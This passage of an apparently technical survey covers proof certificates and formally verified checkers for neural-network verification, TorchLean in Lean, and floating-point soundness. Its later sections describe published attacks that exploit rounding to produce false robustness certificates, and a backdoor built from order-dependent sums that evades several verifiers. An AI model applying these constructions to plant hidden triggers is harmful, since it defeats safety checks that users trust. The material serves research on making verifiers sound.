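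The simplification removes neurons whose values vary little. In the paper's example, two hidden neurons are always 0 and a third stays between 0.09 and 0.11. Their weights to the output are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The simpler network leaves out all three and lets the constant at the output take any value in that range. Marabou can handle this with a pair of inequalities instead of an equation, so its existing proof trees can supply the first part of the certificate. For the second part, a checker would confirm, layer by layer, that each range covers what the removed neurons could have contributed.

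Removing too much makes the property unprovable. For example, removing f₁, which varies from 0 to 3, from the two-input network would make the best bound on y 5. When this happens, the method restores some detail and tries again. It produces a proof only after ordinary verification succeeds on the simpler network, so it spends no time on proofs for failed attempts. The proposal describes the rules for such proofs but does not yet include an implementation, and it is still unknown whether the savings outweigh the extra work of the second part.

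### A format for several verifiers

Farkas vectors suit Marabou because it solves linear constraints with the simplex method. Most of the fastest verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, use bound propagation instead and do not produce these vectors. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer observe in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025) that these verifiers, like Marabou, split on the states of neurons. The certificate they propose therefore records only the splits. For the two-input network, it would contain the input bounds, the negated claim and two cases, z₂ < 0 and z₂ ≥ 0.

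The checker must do more work because the certificate contains no proof that the cases are impossible. It reads the weights from the network file, writes each case as a set of linear constraints with on/off variables for the ReLUs, and uses the commercial solver Gurobi to check whether a solution exists. It accepts the certificate if Gurobi finds no solution in any case.

Duong and colleagues modified two verifiers to write certificates in this format. The format also fits their own verifier, NeuralSAT, introduced in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023). NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, the verifier records the combination and avoids it in the rest of the search. The checker does not need to handle clause learning, because it receives only the final list of cases. In tests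 on 400 problems and 16 networks, the largest with several thousand neurons and millions of parameters, the checker clearly outperformed earlier proof checkers.

The checker is about 800 lines of Python, compared with some 20,000 lines for a leading verifier. But it relies on Gurobi, a large program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so the code that must be trusted is much longer than 800 lines. Duong and colleagues acknowledge that their correctness argument assumes a correct solver, and suggest running several solvers as a safeguard. They also tested the core of the checker with CrossHair, a tool that explores the possible paths through a program up to a limited depth, but this gives a weaker guarantee than the Imandra theorem.

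The two approaches could be combined. A linear-programming solver can usually supply a Farkas vector when it finds that a problem has no solution, and an exact checker could then confirm the vector. The user would no longer have to trust Gurobi, but the certificates would be larger.

### Proving the certifier correct instead

If a verification method is simple enough, one can prove its implementation correct once, so that its answers need no separate certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this for classifiers in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against its specification.

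The program certifies that no change to the input of size at most ε can alter which output is largest. For each pair of outputs i and j, it computes an upper bound L on how fast the difference between them can change as the input changes. If output j is the largest and exceeds every other output i by more than ε times the L for that pair, no input change of size at most ε can make another output the largest.

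The program computes L by multiplying the greatest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. It can ignore ReLUs because they never increase the distance between two vectors. For the last layer, it uses the difference between the two rows of weights that produce i and j.

The operator norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, has no simple formula, and a common way to estimate it approaches the true value from below. A certifier that stopped early would underestimate L and might certify outputs that are not robust. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes further square roots to undo the repeated multiplication. For the first layer of the two-input network, the successive upper bounds are 2.646,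 2.360 and 2.306, and the true value is 2.303. The Dafny program uses exact fractions, truncates them to 16 decimal places at each step to keep them short, and adds a bound on the truncation error to the result.

The program's proof depends on some facts that Tobler and colleagues assume as axioms, including the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and two properties of matrix norms. These are textbook results and almost certainly correct, but they are part of the trusted base, and Dafny would not detect a mistake in how one of them was written down.

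The program certified 95.74% of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3 for a handwritten-digit classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons each. Attacks showed that no method could certify more than about 97.5%. Computing the stretch factors took 17 minutes, and each image then took about 8 milliseconds. For CIFAR-10, a harder image set, preparation took 19 hours, and the program certified 46% of the images at ε = 0.141.

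These results depend on special training that keeps the stretch factors small. For an ordinary network, the product of these factors over many layers could be far too large to certify anything. The program also handles only fully connected ReLU networks without added constants, and it proves only this one kind of robustness, so it could not prove a limit on power imbalance, for example.

The work also shows why a proof about the code itself matters. The method came from an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, and Tobler and colleagues found three faults in that program:

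- To avoid dividing by zero, it added a small number to the length of a vector at each step, which made the stretch factors of layers with very small weights come out too low. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the outputs essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust for ε = 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks on 8,682 of the images that it had certified.
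- If all of a network's outputs were equal, it certified the result as robust for every ε, although the smallest change to the input might tip the balance. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs.
- For weights near the smallest numbers that ordinary arithmetic can represent, rounding made L exactly zero, and the program certified everything.

The first two are programming errors, and a correct proof on paper would not have prevented them. The Dafny proof rules out all three.

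Proving the certifier correct is practical here because the algorithm fits in a few short routines. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, so certificates are more practical for a large verifier.

### What the proofs leave out

Marabou simplifies a query before it starts recording a proof. In the two-input example, this preprocessing might determine that the first ReLU is always active and put a₁ = 0 into the root of the tree. The certificate would then be valid for the simplified problem but would not show that the simplification was correct. Preprocessing sometimes solves a query by itself, and in Desmartin and colleagues' tests such queries produced no proof.

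Smooth activations such as tanh are a larger gap for scientific computing, because Farkas vectors work only with linear constraints and no split makes tanh linear. A certificate for a tanh network would also have to prove that the straight lines around each curve enclose it. Marabou can verify some networks with smooth activations, but it does not produce proofs for the enclosures. So none of the Marabou certificates described here can confirm a bound on the residual of a typical physics-informed network.

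The equations at the root also have to describe the right network. Suppose the network file defines y = f₁ + 3f₂, but the program that translates it into equations reads the 3 as a 2. The certificate with two cases would still pass, and the Imandra theorem would still hold, yet the real network returns 4 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Duong and colleagues' checker reads the network file directly, so it can catch a translation error in the verifier, but its own translation is ordinary Python code that has not been fully proved correct. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their theorem to cover specifications written in languages such as Vehicle, using a translator that is itself proved correct.

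## Checking a network inside a proof assistant: TorchLean

TorchLean, a library for the proof assistant Lean, is designed to make the network in a certificate match the network that people use. A user can define a network, train it, run it, bound its outputs and prove theorems about it, all within Lean, without translating it for a separate verifier.

### Four versions of one network

A scientist usually trains a network as a Python program, exports it to a file, and gives the file to a verifier, which builds its own version. The network that finally runs may be a fourth version, optimised by other software for a particular machine. Each conversion can change the function the network computes.

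Many exporters run the program once and record the operations it performs. George and colleagues point out that this can miss behaviour that did not occur in that run. Suppose a program predicts a pressure and doubles it whenever the temperature is above some threshold. If the exporter recorded a run at a low temperature, the exported file omits the doubling, and a verifier could then prove a pressure limit that the program exceeds. The file format adds another risk. ONNX, a common format, has numbered versions of its operations, and tools can differ in the versions they support.

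Other mismatches come from conventions for combining arrays of different shapes. For example, a network might add 1 to its first output and 5 to its second. If it processes two inputs at once, its outputs form a 2 × 2 table with one row per input, so the program should add 1 to the first column and 5 to the second. If it adds 1 to the first row and 5 to the second instead, it runs without an error message, but the answer for each input depends on its place in the batch.

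### One graph with one meaning

TorchLean represents a network as a list of nodes. Each node has a number, an operation, the numbers of the nodes that feed it, and the shape of its output. A node can use only earlier nodes, so the list also gives the order of calculation. The two-input network from earlier sections, y = f₁ + 2f₂, needs four nodes (leaving out those that store the weights):

| Node | Operation | Takes its input from | Result |
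|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | input | – | x₁, x₂ |
| 2 | linear | 1 | z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₂ − x₁ |
| 3 | ReLU | 2 | f₁, f₂ |
| 4 | linear | 3 | y = f₁ + 2f₂ |

The Lean definition of each operation works for several kinds of number. With ordinary numbers, the inputs x₁ = x₂ = 1 give z = (3, 0), f = (3, 0) and y = 3. With intervals, the same list of operations gives a range of 0 to 5 for y when each input is between 0 and 1. TorchLean also uses the list to compute derivatives and check certificates, so a bound attached to node 2 always refers to the quantity that node 2 computes.

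In TorchLean, an array's shape is part of its type, so Lean rejects a program that combines incompatible shapes before running it. In the 2 × 2 example, both versions have valid shapes, so type checking alone would not catch the mistake. But TorchLean never stretches an array to fit another unless the program states how, which makes the error easier to find.

TorchLean turns the user's program into a graph. George and colleagues proved that this step preserves the program's results for a restricted class of programs that compute outputs from inputs. A proof for every program a user can write is future work. The graph can't contain branches or loops that depend on the data, although a loop with a fixed number of steps can be written out in full.

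These guarantees apply to networks defined in TorchLean, but most scientific networks are written in Python with PyTorch or JAX. According to LeanDojo's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the project's description of its current software, TorchLean can capture the graph of such a program and check the graph's structure and types. These checks narrow the export problem, but they do not prove that the graph matches the Python program. Comparing outputs on sample inputs can reveal a mismatch but cannot rule one out.

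Work in other proof assistants has the same limitation. George and colleagues cite tools by Achim Brucker and Amy Stell (2023) for importing networks into Isabelle and proving safety or correctness properties there. They also cite a formally verified converter for Coq by Leo Gummersbach, Kim Völlinger and Andrei Aleksandrov (2025). Even a perfect converter only preserves the meaning of the file it reads, and that file may differ from the program that someone trained.

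### The checking theorem

TorchLean leaves the hard search to outside tools. They can use any method and run on any hardware, because Lean checks the data they return. The intended theorem has the form

check(G, Φ, C) = true ⟹ Φ(⟦G⟧),

where G is the graph, Φ the property, C the certificate and ⟦G⟧ the function that the graph defines. In words, if the checker accepts the certificate, the network has the property.

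George and colleagues proved the main step for interval certificates, which give a range for every node. The checker recomputes each range from the ranges of the nodes that feed it. If every range passes this check and the network's input lies in its stated range, then the value of every node lies in its range. The proof is by induction on the list of nodes. The claim holds for node 1 by assumption, and the rule for each operation extends it to the next node. The theorem covers only operations whose interval rule has been proved correct.

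Linear bounds work in a similar way, but their proofs cover fewer operations. Where TorchLean has no proved linear rule, it can use intervals instead, which keeps the bounds valid but makes them looser. A certificate can supply the slopes that α-CROWN chose for the ReLUs' lower bounding lines, and the checker only has to confirm that they lie between 0 and 1.

Certificates from branch and bound are harder to check. TorchLean accepts a claim that a ReLU is active only if the interval for its input contains no negative numbers. In the two-input network, z₂ ranges from −1 to 1 over the input square, so the checker would reject a claim that its ReLU is active. The case z₂ ≥ 0 covers only the triangle where x₂ ≥ x₁, and a box of inputs cannot describe that triangle, so the two-case proof from the previous section does not fit this format directly. Cutting the square into smaller boxes, as an earlier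 section did, avoids the problem.

One type of certificate still requires trusting the outside tool that produced it. α,β-CROWN can export the final boxes of its search with a bound for each. LeanDojo's *Verification Certificates* explains that Lean checks whether the boxes nest correctly and whether each stated bound would be good enough to close its case. Lean does not recompute the bounds, so if the verifier wrote 0.2 where the correct lower bound was −0.2, this check could accept the false number. A user therefore needs to know which checker accepted a certificate, since "checked in Lean" can mean either that Lean recomputed the bounds or that it took them as given.

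### The differentiation theorem

Certificates for controllers and differential equations involve derivatives. Most machine-learning software computes derivatives by backpropagation, which starts at the output and works back through the graph, multiplying by the derivative of each operation. If a value feeds several later nodes, the method adds their contributions.

At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, both ReLUs in the two-input network are active. The output changes by 1 for each unit of f₁ and by 2 for each unit of f₂. The input x₁ enters z₁ with weight 2 and z₂ with weight −1, so the output's derivative with respect to x₁ is 2·1 + (−1)·2 = 0. The input x₂ enters both with weight 1, so the derivative with respect to x₂ is 1·1 + 1·2 = 3. Both derivatives are correct because the output equals 3x₂ near this point.

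George and colleagues proved that backpropagation gives the true derivative for every graph in TorchLean whose operations have correct local rules. They proved the local rules separately, so a new network built from the same operations needs no new proof. At 0, where ReLU has no derivative, the program returns a fixed conventional value that the theorem does not cover.

The theorem covers first derivatives in exact arithmetic. Many physics-informed networks also need second derivatives, and applying backpropagation twice would require further proofs. TorchLean instead bounds first and second derivatives in separate passes through the original graph. It does this for smooth operations such as tanh and for networks with few inputs.

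### Which numbers a theorem is about

Computers round numbers, so each statement in TorchLean specifies the kind of number it uses. For example, 32-bit floating point cannot represent 16,777,217, the sum of 16,777,216 and 1, because consecutive floating-point numbers of this size are two apart.

| Kind of number | Result of 16,777,216 + 1 | What Lean can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reals | 16,777,217 | Ordinary mathematical theorems |
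| Intervals with outward rounding | 16,777,216 to 16,777,218 | The range contains the exact result |
| Rounded reals | 16,777,216 | Limits on the rounding error |
| Bit-level model of 32-bit floats | 16,777,216 | The result of each basic operation, including overflow |
| The processor's own floats | 16,777,216 on standard hardware | Nothing without an assumption about the processor |
| Graphics-card code | Normally 16,777,216 | Nothing without an assumption about that code |

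An interval program must round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. With ordinary rounding, both bounds for this sum would be 16,777,216, so the interval would exclude the true answer. George and colleagues report this kind of failure in their numerical tests.

The rounded-real model computes each operation exactly and then rounds the result, which makes errors easy to track through a graph. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are each wrong by at most e, then 2x₁ + x₂ is wrong by at most 3e plus the rounding error of the calculation. The bit-level model reproduces the format of 32-bit floats, including infinities and the special value for undefined results.

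George and colleagues proved that the two models agree for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, as long as no result overflows. Ordinary code can overflow. For example, log(exp(100) + exp(99)) is about 100.3, but exp(100) is too large for a 32-bit float, so a direct calculation returns infinity. Rewriting the expression as 100 + log(1 + exp(−1)) avoids the overflow. The rounded-real model has no infinity, so the failure appears only in the bit-level model.

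With these models, the total error of a surrogate splits into three parts. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, George and colleagues prove that

|target − computed output| ≤ approximation error + error from rounding the weights + error from rounding during the run,

assuming a bound for each part and no overflow. The approximation error usually dominates in practice, and this theorem does not supply it. For a network that solves a differential equation, it has to come from a residual bound and a stability estimate, as in an earlier section.

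The standard for floating-point arithmetic does not prescribe exactly how to round tanh and other smooth activations, so two computers that give identical results for every addition can still differ in the last digit of tanh. TorchLean includes fixed procedures for common functions and can also call Arb, an outside numerical library, for ranges guaranteed to contain the true value. LeanDojo's *External Tools and FFI* describes such a range as powerful evidence but not a Lean proof, because Lean does not check how Arb obtained it.

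Graphics cards cause a different difficulty, because they often add many numbers in parallel, in an order that may vary. In 32-bit arithmetic, (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 is 16,777,216, but 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) is 16,777,218. A proof about one order does not give the exact result of the other. TorchLean can run networks on graphics cards, but it treats the agreement between that code and the Lean definition as an assumption to test. (The next section covers this gap and attacks that exploit rounding.)

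### What TorchLean has verified

George and colleagues tested TorchLean on 30 queries about a fully connected network that recognises handwritten digits. The task in each query is to determine whether the network satisfies a property for every input in a small box. The Lean program returns "safe" if its bounds are tight enough to prove the property and "unknown" otherwise.

| Program | Method | Proved safe | Total time |
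|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | Linear bounds | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | Linear bounds with imported slopes | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| Outside verifier, processor | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| Outside verifier, graphics card | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The outside verifier settled 13 queries, more than twice as many as Lean, but Lean did not check those answers. For now, a user who wants Lean to check every answer has to give up at least seven of them. Importing better slopes made the Lean program faster but did not let it prove anything more. George and colleagues suggest that proving more would require importing tighter ranges for the hidden neurons or splitting the problem into cases.

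Another test used a much simpler classifier for 8 × 8 images of digits. It has no hidden layer, so each of its ten scores is a linear function of the 64 pixels. The classifier was right on 349 of 360 test images, and Lean certified 318 as robust to changes of up to 0.02 in every pixel. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average.

To certify an image, Lean checks that the lowest possible score of the chosen digit is above the highest possible score of every other digit. Bounding each score separately ignores that all the scores depend on the same pixels, so some of the 42 images without a certificate may still be robust. For a linear classifier, bounding the difference between two scores directly gives the exact worst case, so the test mainly shows that the checking process works.

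The controller test shows how slow bit-level arithmetic can be. An outside program first trains a controller and a Lyapunov function. A second stage looks for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions and uses them to improve both networks. George and colleagues ran this second stage with ten candidate states and a single search step. It took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's bit-level model, roughly 80,000 times as long. Nine candidates had a positive loss, which signals an apparent violation, in Python, and seven did in the bit-level model.

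TorchLean also computed an upper bound of about 0.187 on the loss over a small box of states. This bound is above zero, so it does not rule out a violation in the box. The slow arithmetic is unnecessary during the search because a certificate only has to establish that the final controller works, so it makes more sense to search in Python and use Lean for the last check.

### A certificate for a differential-equation network

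LeanDojo's *Scientific ML Verification* divides a certificate for a physics-informed network into four claims:

1. The imported weights fit the stated architecture.
2. The equation in the certificate is the intended one.
3. The residual stays within its limit over the domain.
4. The network respects its boundary conditions or other data.

A user trains the network in Python and exports its weights. Lean reads them, checks their shapes, and computes ranges for the network's output u and the derivatives that appear in the equation. Interval arithmetic then combines these ranges into a range for the residual. The certificate passes if this range lies within the permitted error.

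The one-neuron network û(t) = 1 − tanh t, from the section on differential equations, is an example. For the equation u′ = −u, its residual is û′ + û. When t is between 0.24 and 0.26, û lies between 0.7457 and 0.7646, and û′ lies between −0.9446 and −0.9353. Adding the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds shows that the residual is between −0.1989 and −0.1707. Its actual range is −0.190 to −0.180, so the bound is valid and fairly close. It is tight enough to prove that the residual's absolute value stays below 0.2 on this interval, but not below 0.19.

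It is less clear how much of the domain such a certificate covers. In the main text, George and colleagues write that TorchLean bounds the residual "at verification points". Their appendix states a theorem for the whole domain, assuming that the ranges for u and its derivatives hold throughout it. The code documentation suggests that the actual procedure lies between the two. In LeanDojo's *PINN Core*, a certificate stores a list of points x and a number eps, and the program can build an input box from x − eps to x + eps around each point.

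A bound on such a box covers every input inside it, but the certificate covers the whole domain only if the boxes leave no gaps. Suppose the domain runs from 0 to 1 and eps is 0.01. Fifty boxes centred at 0.01, 0.03, ..., 0.99 cover it completely, but eleven boxes centred at 0, 0.1, ..., 1 cover only a fifth of it, and the residual could be large elsewhere. The documented fields of the certificate include the points and eps but not the ends of the domain, so the user has to check for gaps separately.

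The example that comes with the software is also modest. It uses a small tanh network whose weights follow a fixed rule, and LeanDojo's *PINN Certificate* says that the program is meant to check that Python and Lean compute the same ranges, not to be a full verifier for differential equations. A separate program, described in LeanDojo's *PINN CLI*, can load other weights, bound the residual over any box the user chooses (including the whole domain), and split the box to tighten the bound. George and colleagues give no residual bounds or running times for this case study, so it is hard to compare with the month-long computations by Eiras and colleagues.

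TorchLean has another format that bounds the true solution of an ordinary differential equation. An outside solver proposes a corridor, which is a range of values for each moment, and Lean checks that no solution can leave it. For u′ = −u with u(0) = 1, the lines 1 − t and 1 − 0.9t form a corridor up to t = 0.1. On the lower line, u falls at a rate of at most 1, so a solution cannot drop below it. On the upper line, u falls at a rate of at least 0.91, so a solution cannot rise above it. The true value at t = 0.1 must therefore lie between 0.9 and 0.91, and it is about 0.905. If a network's output stays in the same corridor, it is within 0.01 of the solution at that time, and no separate stability estimate is needed.

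### What "Lean-verified" means

George and colleagues use the label "Lean-verified" for the six digit-recognition queries that the Lean program settled, but Lean does not have a formal proof of each one. They explain in their appendix that the program used the processor's ordinary 64-bit floats for these tests.

Lean accepts a theorem only after its kernel, a small program at the core of the system, has checked the proof. The kernel cannot calculate with the processor's floats. Lean's documentation, as quoted by LeanSearch, states that floating-point addition "does not reduce in the kernel" and that Lean uses C for it instead. So when the checker adds two floats, the kernel cannot confirm the sum.

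The six results are outputs of a compiled program written in Lean, not proofs. Turning one into a proof would require a theorem that the checker is correct despite the rounding in its own arithmetic, and kernel-checkable evidence that the program accepted that particular certificate.

LeanDojo's *Verification*, a chapter of the project's guide, uses more careful terms: "proved" for a theorem about something defined in Lean, "checked" when Lean has recomputed or validated outside data, and "assumed" for the rest. By these definitions, the six queries and the certificate for differential-equation networks are checked but not proved. The certificate also stores its numbers as machine floats.

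The six answers are probably correct. A 64-bit float carries about 16 digits, so rounding would matter only if a bound were extremely close to its limit. But a certificate is supposed to exclude even rare errors, and the Imandra checker from the previous section gives a stronger guarantee against rounding errors because it uses exact arithmetic. Linear bounds on ReLU networks need only addition, multiplication, division and comparison, so they could also be checked with exact fractions, though more slowly. TorchLean already uses exact fractions in its certificates for splines.

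### FloatLib and the current release

TorchLean has changed quickly since the paper first appeared in February 2026. In August, Reservoir, the Lean package index, listed four tagged releases, from version 1.0 on 11 May to version 1.3 on 14 July, and a newer build from 4 August.

The most relevant addition for scientific computing is FloatLib, a separate library that now supplies TorchLean's number formats and proofs about rounding. A user can choose 32-bit, 128-bit or custom precision. LeanDojo describes a FloatLib tool that reads the Lean code of an operation and proves a bound on its rounding error for every standard binary format. The project runs this tool on all its registered operations and records how well it does on each, so a later change cannot weaken a result unnoticed. These bounds could supply the missing theorem about rounding in the checker, but each depends on stated assumptions,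 such as limits on the size of the inputs.

The project now also has a proved derivative rule for every operation in its main table, apart from two special cases. Each rule covers all of the operation's numerical inputs, at the points where the derivative exists. The rules still assume exact arithmetic.

TorchLean now runs its graphics-card calculations through LibTorch, the C++ library underlying PyTorch. This makes TorchLean more practical for larger networks, but LibTorch is a large body of code and, as LeanDojo notes, the Lean proofs do not cover it.

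## Matching the certificate to the arithmetic that runs

TorchLean's proofs do not cover the graphics card's arithmetic. Most other certificates ignore rounding and describe a network computed with exact numbers, although the deployed program rounds almost every result. A property with a valid certificate can therefore still fail on the computer that runs the network.

### Why one sum can have two answers

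A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Consecutive numbers just above 1 are about 0.0000001 apart, and the gap doubles each time the numbers double in size. At 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, adding 1 has no effect, as in the previous section's example, so the order of a sum matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0,

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

Each neuron in a network adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and a graphics card splits that work among many threads. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain what determines the order of the additions in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. Each thread adds the values it holds, groups of 32 threads combine their totals, and the groups then combine theirs through shared memory. The number of values per thread therefore affects which numbers are added first. Libraries choose such settings for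 speed, based partly on the size of the matrices, so an input can produce slightly different outputs when processed alone and in a batch. Some programs also let each thread add its partial sum to a common total as soon as it finishes. The order then depends on when each thread finishes, so two runs on the same card with the same inputs can give different results.

### Two places where rounding can break a guarantee

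A verifier's own rounding can make its bounds wrong. Suppose a network's output must not exceed 3, but its true maximum is 3.00000001. A verifier that works in 32-bit floating point and rounds to the nearest number stores the maximum as 3 and reports a proof that the output stays within the limit, although the output exceeds it even in exact arithmetic.

A deployed program can also exceed a bound that the verifier computed correctly. If the exact maximum output is 2.99999999, then 3 is a correct upper bound, but accumulated rounding errors may make the program return 3.0000002. A checker that uses exact fractions, such as the one in Imandra, prevents wrong bounds but not this mismatch. Preventing the mismatch requires practical soundness, which means that the bound holds for the rounded arithmetic the program performs.

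Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to systematically exploit rounding errors against verifiers. They targeted MIPVerify, which uses the Gurobi solver. Gurobi computes in 64-bit floating point without guaranteed rounding, while the networks ran in 32-bit.

The researchers started from 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 colour photographs that MIPVerify had certified as robust. They dimmed each image, aiming for a brightness within 10⁻⁷ of the point where the verifier's result would change. They then used the verifier to find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the classification, and adjusted its pixels at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, looking for a version that the deployed program would classify differently. They tested five ways of computing a convolution (a common type of layer) in PyTorch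 on each image, and showed that the certificate was false in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these, and the other four methods accounted for 8 to 18 each.

CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, so it made no false claim about the dimmed images. Jia and Rinard then built a network to defeat CROWN. In exact arithmetic, the maximum input to one of its neurons is exactly zero, so the neuron never switches on. Rounding pushes the input slightly above zero, and the classification changes. The attack worked on all five implementations.

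### Networks that change with the machine

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, claim more broadly that none of the verifiers they know of is practically sound. A sum of three numbers is enough to show why. A careful verifier adds 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 from left to right with outward rounding (lower bounds down, upper bounds up). Every step is exact, so the verifier's range contains only 16,777,218. A deployed program that starts with the large number gets 16,777,216, which is outside the range. CROWN and similar methods reduce to the same interval arithmetic on such a sum, so they have the same problem. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the exact answer is also 16,777,218.

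A verifier could cover every order if it could compute the smallest and largest results that any order can give. Sorting the numbers by size does not reliably find these extremes, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding them is NP-hard in general.

To show that the gap can be exploited, they added a backdoor to a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. The backdoor's trigger is a neuron whose weights form one of the sums below, where ω is the smallest positive number at which adding 1 has no effect (16,777,216 in 32-bit floating point). If the sum comes out wrong, the network's accuracy falls to 0.11%.

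| Network | Sum in the added neuron | Harmful result | Settings where it occurred | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω | 0 | 32-bit arithmetic | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | four copies of ω/4, then 1, then four of −ω/4, all repeated 15 times | anything but 0 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 512 copies of 2/512, then ω − ω | 0 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 512 copies of 1, then ω − ω | 0 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

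The eight settings combined two software libraries, a processor or a graphics card, and batches of one or ten images. With PyTorch on a graphics card, the Order1 network was 0.11% accurate on single images and 98.11% accurate on batches of ten.

The ten configurations came from eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN, DeepPoly and DeepZ. For the one configuration that computed in 32 bits, the precision network misbehaved in 64-bit arithmetic instead. A verifier passed if it certified none of the first 100 test images. All passed on Order1, because ordinary left-to-right interval arithmetic covers the harmful values. Szász and colleagues attribute the passes on Order2 to luck, such as wider intervals or an unusual order of operations inside the verifier. DeepPoly and DeepZ failed on Order3, although their developers had claimed soundness under floating-point arithmetic.

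In exact arithmetic, the Order2 and Order3 sums are 2 and 512, both harmless, so the verifiers were right about the exact networks, but they would still have misled the networks' users. The evidence from Order3 is weaker than the evidence from Order2 because the harmful result requires ω to come first or second in the sum, and none of the eight settings put it there.

### When nobody is attacking the network

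These attacks need either huge weights that cancel, which ordinary training rarely produces, or an input tuned to about one part in ten million, which ordinary data rarely contain.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much floating-point rounding matters for the certifier proved correct in Dafny. That certifier computes in exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. Murray found false certificates for all three of the certifier's image classifiers, but they concerned input changes of only 0.00000004 to 0.000002. A search of ordinary test images found none at the usual permitted changes of 0.141 to 0.3.

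Murray then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect at the output. This barely changed the function the classifier computes in exact arithmetic, or its accuracy. The certifier, which does not account for rounding, still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but the search now found counterexamples for 24 of them. With a larger constant, the same change to a classifier of colour photographs led to false certificates for 370 images, or 7.9% of those certified.

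*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, an online book, reports a measured difference of about 0.000016 between the outputs of a digit classifier in 32-bit arithmetic and those of a 64-bit copy. An error of that relative size makes no practical difference if a certificate for a power-grid surrogate proves that a generator's output stays below 295 megawatts and the limit is 300.

Even without an attacker, rounding can matter when a program repeats a calculation many times. A simulation clock that adds 0.1 seconds a million times in 32-bit arithmetic ends at about 100,958 seconds instead of 100,000. Each step's rounding error is tiny, but the errors have the same sign over long stretches, so they add up. A network that advances a simulation step by step can accumulate errors in the same way, and an unstable system amplifies them.

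Subtracting nearly equal numbers can also produce a large relative error. Near atmospheric pressure, about 101,325 pascals, consecutive 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0078 pascals apart. Rounding two such pressures can therefore make their difference wrong by 0.0078 pascals, which is 39% of a true difference of 0.02 pascals. The power-balance condition in the grid benchmark also subtracts large flows to leave a small imbalance, but its tolerance of 0.001 per-unit allows more rounding error.

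Low precision makes this worse. Near 290 kelvin, consecutive numbers are 0.25 apart in the standard 16-bit format and 2 apart in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on a language model running in bfloat16, whose accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points with the batch size and the number and type of graphics cards.

The certified margin can leave almost no room for rounding error, because a verifier usually stops as soon as its bound falls below the limit. For a Lyapunov function, the required decrease shrinks to zero near the target, so rounding error will eventually exceed it however good the controller is. Comparing the certified margin with the difference between 32-bit and 64-bit runs on many inputs gives a quick estimate of the risk. A margin thousands of times larger than any observed difference is reassuring, though it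 isn't a proof.

### Adding a proved allowance for rounding

Outward rounding prevents the verifier's own arithmetic from producing a wrong bound. It loosens the bounds slightly and slows the computation. The bounds also hold for the deployed program if it adds in the same order and precision, but they can fail otherwise, as the three-number sum above shows.

A tempting shortcut is to verify a slightly stricter property, for example by allowing input changes of 0.1 when only 0.09999 is needed. Jia and Rinard warn that a guessed allowance guarantees nothing, because a network's weights can magnify rounding errors by any factor. The allowance has to come from a proof. For a sum of n products, a standard result limits the rounding error, apart from a minute term for numbers close to zero, to

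((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit arithmetic. This holds for every order of addition. If the sizes of 1,000 products add up to 900 megawatts, the error is at most about 0.054 megawatts. For the Order3 neuron in 32 bits, the formula allows an error of about 1,000, which is more than the exact value of 512, so a verifier that used it would not overlook the harmful result.

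Repeating such worst-case estimates layer after layer makes the final bound too loose. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* proves a worst-case bound of 5,100 for the digit classifier whose measured error was 0.000016. The network has only two hidden layers, yet the bound is over 100 million times the measured error, which makes it useless as an allowance.

Murray's method keeps the allowance small for one kind of certificate. The Dafny certifier, as described earlier, requires the winning output's lead to exceed L·ε, an upper limit on how much an input change of size ε can reduce it. Simply increasing L cannot account for rounding, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead requires

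lead − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ covers rounding at the certified input, where the program computes the lead, and E₂ covers rounding at any other input within ε. If the lead is 0.50, L·ε is 0.40 and E₁ + E₂ is 0.03, the certificate holds with 0.07 to spare.

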